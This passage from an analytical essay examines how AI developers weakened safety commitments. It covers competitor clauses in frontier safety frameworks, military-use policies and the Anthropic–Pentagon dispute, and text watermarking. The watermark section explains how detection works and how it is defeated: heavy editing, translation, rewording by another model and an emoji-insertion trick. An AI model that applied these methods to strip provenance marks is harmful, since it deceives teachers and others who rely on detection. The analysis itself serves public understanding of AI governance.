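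OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It may have little need for an exception with four conditions if it can call its own rules ambiguous, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests. The risk of lawsuits may also deter it. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognises a risk, installs safeguards and then weakens them because of a competitor could hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

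### The terms at Google, Meta and xAI

| Current text | What can change the safeguards | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similarly capable public models with weaker protections, among other factors | "The appropriate governance function" | No duty to announce a loosening; it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
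| Meta, April 2026 | Its assessment of the remaining risk, informed by comparable models and industry practice | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | A report on each frontier release, with the reasons for releasing it |
| xAI, June 2026 | Its own evaluations; its criteria for accepting a risk do not mention rivals | Internal governance structures | Serious incidents, to the authorities, where the law requires it |

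Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats rivals' models as one of several factors in deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Its security against theft can also be adequate if it matches that of comparable models. Google may therefore fall to a rival's level in this respect, while OpenAI must stay above it.

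Google does not list rivals' models as a factor when it judges its safeguards against misaligned models. This is sensible, because one company's uncontrollable model does not make another's any safer. In September 2025, Google also removed a broader condition. The February version of its safety framework had said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

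In 2026, Meta moved away from comparing its models with those of rivals. Under its first framework, a model reached the most serious category only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would not happen without that model. A rival's equally capable model could therefore have kept Meta's below the threshold. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now mainly uses a broader test, whether the model would "substantially contribute", although the old phrase remains in part of the definition of the highest category. For several hacking scenarios, Meta also compares its model with what people could do without any frontier AI, so a rival's release cannot change the result.

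The same revision replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". That description fits the threshold, which is now easier to reach, better than it fits what happens once a model reaches it.

xAI shows that a framework can be weak without a competitor clause. xAI (2025) said its framework outlined "quantitative thresholds", but the criteria for accepting risks in xAI (2026) contain no numbers, and the company says it may change its safeguards. It fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A company with rules this loose does not need an exception to do less.

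### Marginal risk

These clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 2% chance of happening each year without AI, and a rival's poorly protected model raises that chance to 5%. A second company's model would also raise it to 5% if it were the only one available, but with the rival's model already out, the second model raises the chance only from 5% to 5.2%. The second model therefore adds 3 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but 0.2 points compared with a world that already has the rival's model.

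Measuring added danger is often sensible. If a chatbot only repeats what is in every chemistry textbook, blocking its answers achieves little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The difficulty is choosing the baseline. To decide whether a model is dangerous, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, comparing the help the model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. But under the competitor clause, the safeguards OpenAI then requires can change whenever a rival releases a model.

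Other industries sometimes compare risks too, but usually in a way that raises the safety standard. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. When the best railways improve, new ones must improve too. A competitor clause lowers the standard because it compares a company with a careless rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

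A company also has to establish how capable its rival's model is and how well it is safeguarded. Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they mostly have to rely on published claims, which may exaggerate its abilities, and on its visible behaviour, which may not reveal all of its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so companies can get better evidence if both sides cooperate. Without that evidence, a company in a hurry to launch has an incentive to conclude that its rival's model is capable and poorly safeguarded.

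### How one developer can set the floor

Suppose four developers have similarly capable models with protection levels of 9, 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and each has a clause that lets it lower its protection to one point above the weakest developer's. The first three could then all drop to 4 without breaking any rule, even though the fourth has changed nothing. The average would fall from 6.75 to 3.75.

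If the weakest developer later drops to 1, the others may drop to 2. If it improves to 6 before they act, they may drop only to 7, so the developer already at 7 has to stay there. The least careful developer therefore determines how far the others may drop. The one-step margin, like OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective", keeps the careful companies above the weakest one but still lets them drop most of the way to its level.

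The danger stays the same for only one kind of attacker, even though, as a defender of the clause could point out, attackers were always free to use the model at level 3. Suppose each level of protection blocks another 10% of attempts, so level 9 blocks 90% and level 3 blocks 30%, and outcomes on different models are independent.

| How the attacker behaves | Chance of success at 9, 8, 7 and 3 | Chance of success at 4, 4, 4 and 3 |
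|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the weakest model | 70% | 70% |
| Picks one model at random | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| Tries all four | 85% | 98% |

The claim that nothing has changed is true only in the top row. Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the numbers, arguing that total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the weakest model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using another model as well. They consider the last condition unlikely because models have different strengths that an attacker can combine.

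Loss of control is worse still. If two poorly protected models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. OpenAI's clause makes no exception for this kind of risk, even though self-improving AI is one of the three dangers it covers.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of six companies treats any increase in total risk below 5% as not meaningful, and each in turn makes a change that adds 4%. Each change passes the company's own test, but together they raise total risk by about 27%. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that measuring risk against competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards".

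### Do strict rules drive people to worse products?

One defence of competitor clauses is that a company can do harm by keeping strict rules when its competitors don't. If its filters annoy customers or delay its products, people may move to a rival with weaker safeguards and be less protected than before.

The four developers make it possible to estimate how many people would have to move. Suppose the company at level 9 keeps its safeguards and loses a fraction *x* of its customers to the company at level 3. The average protection of its original customers is then

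9 × (1 − *x*) + 3 × *x* = 9 − 6*x*.

If it falls to level 4 and loses nobody, they all get 4. Staying at 9 is therefore better for them unless *x* is above five sixths, or 83%. A safeguard against biological weapons seems unlikely to drive away that many people, since most customers never encounter it.

The defence works better for a small loosening. Falling from 9 to 8 would protect those customers better if staying at 9 drove more than one sixth of them to the weakest rival. A filter that keeps rejecting innocent questions might drive away that many, but then the company should have evidence that people are leaving and where they are going. OpenAI's four conditions concern what the rival has built, and none requires evidence that anyone has switched to it.

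People who want to misuse a model are probably the first to leave a strict company, but they won't all get what they want elsewhere. Some will give up, some will choose a less capable model, and each extra attempt is another chance for somebody to notice them. This weakens the defence that a company can loosen its rules because these people would go to a competitor anyway.

### Is an open clause more honest?

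The other defence is that every safety promise is conditional in practice, and a company should admit it. Anthropic, for example, promised to pause and later abandoned that promise. But OpenAI wrote its condition down in advance and described it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's new version. An employee, customer or regulator who read the clause knew what OpenAI might do.

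This argument is good but incomplete. A known exception with four conditions is better than an absolute promise that a company will rewrite under pressure, because outsiders can check whether the company has met the conditions. But they can check only if they know the company has used the exception. OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, though it does not have to disclose how rivals' models influence its ordinary safety decisions. Google does not have to announce any loosening of its safety rules.

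Conditional rules can also deter a competitor from lapsing, which an absolute promise cannot do. If one company in the two-company example credibly threatens to match a lapse, the other has a reason not to lapse, because both would end up worse off than before. Askell and colleagues thought this kind of retaliation could help companies cooperate.

The current clauses are poorly designed for this purpose. A threat deters only a company that has something to lose, and the developer at level 3 is already doing what it wants. The careful companies could press it to improve by promising to restore their own safeguards if it did, but OpenAI's clause includes no such promise. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes closer, since its appendix also requires more of Anthropic when all of its leading competitors are careful.

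## Bans on military and surveillance use

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules on military work between January 2024 and February 2025. A year later the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic give up its last two restrictions, and punished the company when it refused.

### What a company can see on a classified network

A usage policy is part of a contract. For ordinary customers, Anthropic also enforces it technically, by training Claude to decline harmful requests and running separate filters that monitor for misuse and sometimes intervene. These measures can also interfere with a government's legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

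The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not change the model or switch it off after supplying it to the department or one of its main contractors. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

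A spy agency's questions reveal what it knows and what it is looking for, so letting a supplier read them would be a security risk. Without that access, Anthropic would learn of a violation only if the customer reported it or somebody leaked it, and leaking classified information is a crime. A contract can still influence behaviour, because government lawyers read it and officials may not want to break it knowingly. The Pentagon evidently thought Anthropic's terms mattered, because it fought hard to remove them.

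Meta has even less control over Llama, because people who download the weights have no account that it could close.

### Four changes in thirteen months

| Company and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Banned using its service to "develop or use weapons" or to harm people |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | The same usage policy for government agencies as for other customers | Exceptions for selected agencies, at first for analysing foreign intelligence |
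| Meta, November 2024 | Banned "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Kept the ban but waived it for US defence and security agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | Pledged not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Dropped the list of excluded uses and promised "appropriate human oversight" |

The news site The Intercept noticed that OpenAI had removed its ban on military use, a change the company presented as part of a rewrite to make its policies clearer. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools to secure open-source software, but it was unclear whether the old policy allowed this. It had also discussed ways to prevent suicide among veterans.

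If the old ban ruled out work like that, it was too broad, but OpenAI could have written exceptions for those projects and kept the ban on warfare. The new wording also permits work much closer to combat, such as analysing intelligence for a commander, as long as it does not count as using a weapon. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to help the arms maker Anduril defend against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Both deals came long after the policy change, so they do not prove that OpenAI made it for money, but the company could hardly have signed either under the old ban.

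Anthropic loosened its military rules several times before it became known for refusing to do so. Its first exceptions allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to detect sabotage campaigns or give early warning of military action. It kept its bans on weapons design and malicious hacking. In November 2024 it began supplying Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive hacking operations and some intelligence collection, according to the court.

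Meta announced its waiver three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an old Llama model for military use. Meta replied that this was unauthorised, but it had no way to stop them. Its ban therefore restrained American contractors, who obey licences, more than the Chinese army. Meta argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world's standard, but the timing suggests that it also wanted to answer the embarrassing report. The waiver brought in little money directly because Meta gives Llama away.

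Google's pledge was the oldest and had cost it the most. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Leaked emails put the work at $15 million to begin with and showed that Google hoped for as much as $250 million a year. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest. As OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) recounts, Google let the contract lapse and then pledged to keep its AI out of weapons. That October it also pulled out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles. (It did not give up military customers altogether, and in 2022 it became one of four companies sharing cloud work worth up to $9 billion.)

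When Google removed the pledge, it cited competition between countries. In its announcement, it described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. Three of its main rivals had already opened their models to defence customers, so the pledge had also become a bigger commercial handicap than it was in 2018. Google did not mention this handicap, so it is an inference.

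All four companies made some version of the national security argument, which is that democratic armies will use worse tools if the best AI developers refuse to work with them, while authoritarian governments can order their own companies to help. Supporters add that elected governments should decide how a country defends itself, and that a participating company can at least advise on what its model does badly.

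The case for working with an army is fairly strong, but it does not follow that a supplier should accept every use. A company can help analyse satellite pictures and still refuse to let its model choose whom to kill. The argument about authoritarian rivals would also justify dropping any limit that a rival government lacks.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two:

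- Lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic did not object to such weapons for all time. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, given how serious a mistake would be.
- Mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. American agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, for instance, and AI could combine millions of such scraps into a profile of almost anyone.

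On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic was worried about. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and denied any interest in weapons that work "without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

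If that was true, Anthropic's limits would barely have restricted the Pentagon. But the Pentagon could argue that Anthropic gained nothing by banning what was already illegal. The real dispute was over who would decide doubtful cases and what would happen if the rules changed. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each strike, and the department can rewrite that policy itself.

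A misunderstanding may have made matters worse. The US military captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, reportedly using Claude. An Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about it. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, took this as a sign that Anthropic might interfere with an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude.

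Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which could shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

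The Pentagon offered a compromise during those three days. According to PPC Land, Amodei said the draft seemed to accept Anthropic's limits but let the department set them aside "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". That exception would have cancelled the limits, since the department could use it whenever it liked. Anthropic publicly refused the offer on 26 February.

President Trump responded the next afternoon by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian projects. The formal label, issued on 3 March, was narrower and covered work on national security systems. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

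### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the break. It said it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and letting its models direct autonomous weapons, and it added a third limit, on automated decisions with high stakes for individuals. It would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared employees involved. Altman said he had asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms.

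However, OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes, the wording that Anthropic had rejected. The part that OpenAI published excluded autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to those rules as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon could not widen it by rewriting them later. This addresses Anthropic's worry about later rule changes but not its worry about surveillance, because current law already allows a good deal of it. Axios reported that critics of the deal raised the same objection.

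Within days OpenAI negotiated an amendment that explicitly prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that used personal data bought from companies. Altman admitted that he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Amodei had called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in a note to his staff, and apologised for the note after it leaked.

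The label "safety theater" was probably too harsh. OpenAI's wording is weaker than Anthropic's, but OpenAI can enforce some of its limits by running its own filters, while Anthropic could enforce none of its limits. However, outsiders cannot check how well those filters work on a classified network or what OpenAI's cleared employees can see there.

The episode closely resembles the two-company example, in which the company that keeps a safeguard alone loses business to the one that gives way. The match is imperfect because OpenAI kept some limits, and the amendment brought it closer to Anthropic's position. But Hegseth could risk an ultimatum because he had another supplier ready. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best American models.

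### In the courts

Hegseth had applied the supply chain label under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both, and the cases went to different courts.

| 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the labels |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other label |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims |
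| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other label by two votes to one |

The law at issue in the San Francisco case concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a sensitive system. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had backed away from its claim that the company had a secret way into its deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI systems. That left only a lack of trust, which officials had tied to Anthropic's criticism of them in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She also noted that agencies were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

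The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the majority in Washington decided that the law applies even without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the military can't use the old version forever. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company would not accept a contract term, not because of its views on AI.

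The judges in the majority were right that a future Claude could refuse military work, since any company that trains a model can train it to refuse things. But OpenAI, Google and xAI could do the same with their models, and the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

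Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI that shuts down unexpectedly and makes a military operation fail. That would be alarming, but it is a better argument against technical refusals than against Anthropic's two limits, which were contract terms. Anthropic had no way to stop Claude mid-operation. The government's lawyer made a somewhat stronger argument at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", meaning that a supplier who adds restrictions once might do so again. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer with that worry could buy from somebody else.

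On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects it to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

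For now, the label under the 2018 law stands and keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. When the April ruling had the same effect, MeriTalk explained that other agencies could still work with Anthropic and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. Removing Claude from the military's own systems took longer than planned because so many of them used it. The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had finally stopped using Claude and had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

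### What Anthropic's limits still allowed

Apart from its two refusals, Anthropic permitted a great deal of military work. Claude was part of Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract and that has the same origins as the project Google abandoned. The platform suggests and ranks targets and helps match weapons to them. The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's ban. American forces used the platform in that war, during the months the Pentagon had given itself to replace Claude.

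On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 120 children. Several investigations concluded that it was probably an American Tomahawk. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude helped select the target. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said it did not violate Anthropic's policies. He said Anthropic's principle is that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had obeyed it. He also said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models.

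The Next Web points out that the two statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how the military used Claude can't know whether it followed the principle. Amodei did present this as his belief, not as fact. He could reasonably presume that a person approved the strike, as the military's rules expect, but he had no independent evidence.

Critics also doubt that a human decision means much at such speed. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, which is too fast for a single officer to have examined each one properly. But fifty officers sharing the work evenly could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners presumably chose some of the targets well before the war. The pace alone therefore doesn't show that the review was a formality, but it does show that Anthropic's rule is incomplete, because a ten-second review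 would satisfy it as well as an hour-long one.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, called Anthropic's two limits "reasonable" in February and said he had more sympathy for the company than he'd had for Google in 2018. In June he warned that putting Claude into the targeting system could weaken human judgement, and that a thousand targets are not necessarily the right ones. The two positions are compatible if one thinks Anthropic's limits were sensible but too few.

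A stricter policy might have set a minimum review time or required the military to keep records for an independent inspector to examine. Anthropic would have had trouble getting the Pentagon to agree to either, given what happened when it asked for much less.

### Revenue, coercion and belief

The direct revenue from these contracts was small. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, when its annual sales were running at roughly $4 billion. But a first contract can lead to others, and many companies that sell to the government want AI they can also use in their defence work. After the ban, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions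 of dollars". The company had a reason to estimate high, but access to the government was clearly worth far more than the contract.

There is no public evidence that the government forced any of the four changes of 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon was an attractive customer, and the companies changed their rules in ways that let them serve it. When it first asked Anthropic for "all lawful uses", it was still acting as an ordinary buyer that could take its money elsewhere, and Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions at that stage. The ultimatum of February 2026 was coercion because it threatened Anthropic's business with others. Lin made a similar distinction, ruling that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic so broadly.

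A change in belief is the hardest cause to check, because the companies' new beliefs suited their interests. Many people in the industry became more worried about China in these years, and Meta loosened its rules with little direct revenue at stake. Google may sincerely believe that democracies need to lead in AI, but it kept its pledge through seven years of rivalry with China and dropped it when its American competitors were already selling to the Pentagon.

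A company's beliefs are easier to judge when it acts against its interests. Anthropic risked billions of dollars over two clauses it had no technical means of enforcing, so it probably meant what it said about them. It also gained some popularity with customers, but it could not have counted on that when it refused.

The government's response changes the incentives for every other supplier. In the version of the two-company example where customers reward a safeguard, keeping it was better by 1 whatever the rival did. If the government imposes a penalty of more than 1 for keeping it, dropping it becomes the better choice again. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label. If the appeals ruling stands, OpenAI will face that choice whenever the Pentagon objects to one of OpenAI's remaining limits.

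## Watermarks and labels on AI-made content

A watermark is a signal that a developer places in AI-made text, images, sound or video so that a detector can later recognise where it came from. The European Union has used the law to bring watermarks for AI-written text into use. OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2023 but did not release one until October 2026, reportedly because it feared that users would switch to a chatbot without one.

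### How a text watermark works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word), then picks one at random, with likelier words picked more often. A watermark hides a pattern in these picks.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a scheme that uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, for example half and half. The division looks random and changes at every step. The scheme adds a bonus, *δ*, to the score of each favoured word, which multiplies the odds of picking a favoured word by *e*<sup>*δ*</sup>. If the two halves were equally likely to begin with, a bonus of 0.85 raises the chance of picking a favoured word from 50% to 70%.

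A detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt. It works out which words the key favoured and counts them. In text that owes nothing to the key, about half the words will be favoured by luck. If *G* out of *T* words are favoured, the count lies

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

standard deviations above chance. For 140 favoured words out of 200, where chance would give 100, this is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Luck would produce such a result roughly once in 100 million texts. With a cut-off of 4, the detector wrongly flags about three texts in 100,000.

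This method slightly changes how often the model uses each word. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out an alternative at OpenAI in autumn 2022 that avoids this, as he recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*. The key gives each candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the highest value of *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the word's probability. Suppose the next word has a 60% chance of being "overcast" and a 40% chance of being "grey", and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Their values are 0.32 and 0.77, so the model writes "grey". The numbers change with the preceding words, and over many such choices "overcast" still comes up 60% of the time. But the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*, which someone with the key can check.

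The text version of Google's SynthID works on a similar principle. Candidate words compete in a small tournament, and the key determines which word wins each match. Anthropic uses a version of this for Claude.

### What weakens the signal

Short texts are hard to classify because *z* grows only with the square root of the length. A 50-word text with the same 70% share of favoured words has a *z* of 2.8, well below the cut-off of 4. The signal is also weak where the model has little choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Computer code and light proofreading also leave few choices.

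Editing weakens the signal by more than the share of words replaced. Suppose someone replaces a random quarter of the 200 words, and each division of the vocabulary depends on one preceding word. A word still carries the signal only if both it and the word before it survive, which has a probability of 56%. The expected number of favoured words falls from 140 to about 122, and *z* falls to 3.2. If each division depends on four preceding words, only 24% of the words still carry the signal and *z* is 1.3.

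Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's tests of textGrain, the text watermark the company released in 2026. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught about 80% of watermarked psychology passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

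Translating a text or having another model reword it replaces nearly every word. An even simpler trick, which Aaronson mentions, is to ask the chatbot to put an emoji between the words and then delete the emojis. Researchers are working on watermarks in the meaning of a text, which would be harder to remove, but theoretical work suggests that no method can be foolproof. People who run a model on their own computers can usually turn off the software that adds the watermark. An unmarked text may therefore be a person's writing, an edited chatbot answer or the output of a different model.

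### The White House pledge

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking text?*, they promised to develop technology to "clearly watermark AI-generated content", including text, video, audio and images.

OpenAI described its promise more narrowly. That month it withdrew an earlier tool that tried to recognise AI writing without a watermark and could confidently identify only 26% of it. In the notice, which Times Higher Education quotes, OpenAI said it was researching better methods for text but had made a commitment only for "audio or visual content". On this reading, OpenAI did not break its promise by failing to watermark text. The case is still a good test of the race argument, because OpenAI had built the safeguard and asked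 its users what they would do if it were switched on.

### The watermark OpenAI kept back

Hendrik Kirchner, a researcher at OpenAI, implemented and tested Aaronson's scheme. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had still not released it. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the method was 99.9% effective given enough text, and releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

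OpenAI commissioned two surveys in April 2023, according to the Journal's report, quoted in Willison (2024). People around the world supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

The last question matches the two-company example almost exactly, since only one company keeps the safeguard. It does not measure how many people would leave if every chatbot had a watermark. Survey answers also predict behavior poorly, and using ChatGPT less does not mean abandoning it. Even so, a company competing for users would find the figure hard to ignore.

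OpenAI gave other reasons in public. In a statement quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, it said the method worked well against local changes such as paraphrasing, but that translation, rewording by another model and inserted characters made it "trivial to circumvention by bad actors". OpenAI also worried that a watermark might stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

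The first reason is technically sound, but a watermark would still catch many essays that students paste in from a chatbot unchanged. OpenAI has since released a text watermark with the same general weakness. The worry about non-native writers is also reasonable, but it differs from the problem with detectors that judge style, which can mistake a foreign student's own plain English for AI writing. A watermark detector looks for the key's pattern, so it should make that mistake no more often for foreign students than for anyone else. OpenAI was worried about people who had used ChatGPT, perhaps only to correct their English, and might suffer if a teacher or employer found out. Those people also had an obvious reason to switch to another chatbot, so OpenAI's concern for its users and its concern for its market share were both reasons to withhold the watermark.

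The users who feared false accusations had reason to worry. If "99.9% effective" meant one false alarm for every 1,000 human-written texts, a university that checked 50,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 50.

The evidence for a commercial cause is unusually good. It comes from internal documents that the Journal saw and from the scheme's inventor, who writes that OpenAI's leaders were "worried mostly about risks to the product", meaning that customers would dislike it and move to a competitor. Information Age quotes the Journal's finding that staff wavered between OpenAI's commitment to transparency and "their desire to attract and retain users". OpenAI itself spoke only of a "deliberate approach" and of effects beyond the company, so it has not confirmed the reported commercial cause.

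### Google's live test

Google added its SynthID watermark to Gemini despite facing the same competition. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Google researchers' October 2024 claim that, to their knowledge, this was the first text watermark used at scale.

Google DeepMind tested its SynthID text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Some users received watermarked text and others ordinary text, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

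The test is good evidence that the watermark did not make the writing worse. It does not show whether users would leave if a teacher could detect their use of Gemini, which is closer to what OpenAI had asked about. Google heavily restricted who could check for its text watermark, so Gemini users had little reason to fear detection. Aaronson points out that this restriction made the watermark of limited use to his academic colleagues, who wanted to catch cheating.

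### Labels on images, sound and video

Images can carry a watermark in their pixels or a label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture. The usual standard for these labels comes from C2PA, an industry coalition whose Content Credentials record a file's origin and edits. A cryptographic signature lets software check who issued the label.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company now uses both metadata and pixel watermarks. Metadata can hold much more information than a watermark, but a screenshot, a change of format or an upload to another website may strip it out. A watermark is more likely to survive these changes.

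OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to DALL-E 3 images in 2024, two years before the EU's labelling duties applied. It added SynthID, a watermark from its direct competitor Google, to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Anyone can upload an image or audio file to an OpenAI website to check for either mark. However, OpenAI would not release its own watermark for text because it feared losing users to rivals.

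According to C2PA, OpenAI said in 2024 that it would attach Content Credentials, a form of metadata, to videos made with Sora, its video generator. When it opened Sora to the public that December, it also put a visible watermark on the videos by default, but subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could download them without it. OpenAI may have seen this as a professional feature, since film-makers don't want a logo in their footage. Still, it let customers pay to avoid the only label that most viewers would notice. The unmarked videos kept their metadata, but people watching a clip on social media don't normally inspect metadata, and uploading the clip might have removed it.

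### Labelling laws and their postponements

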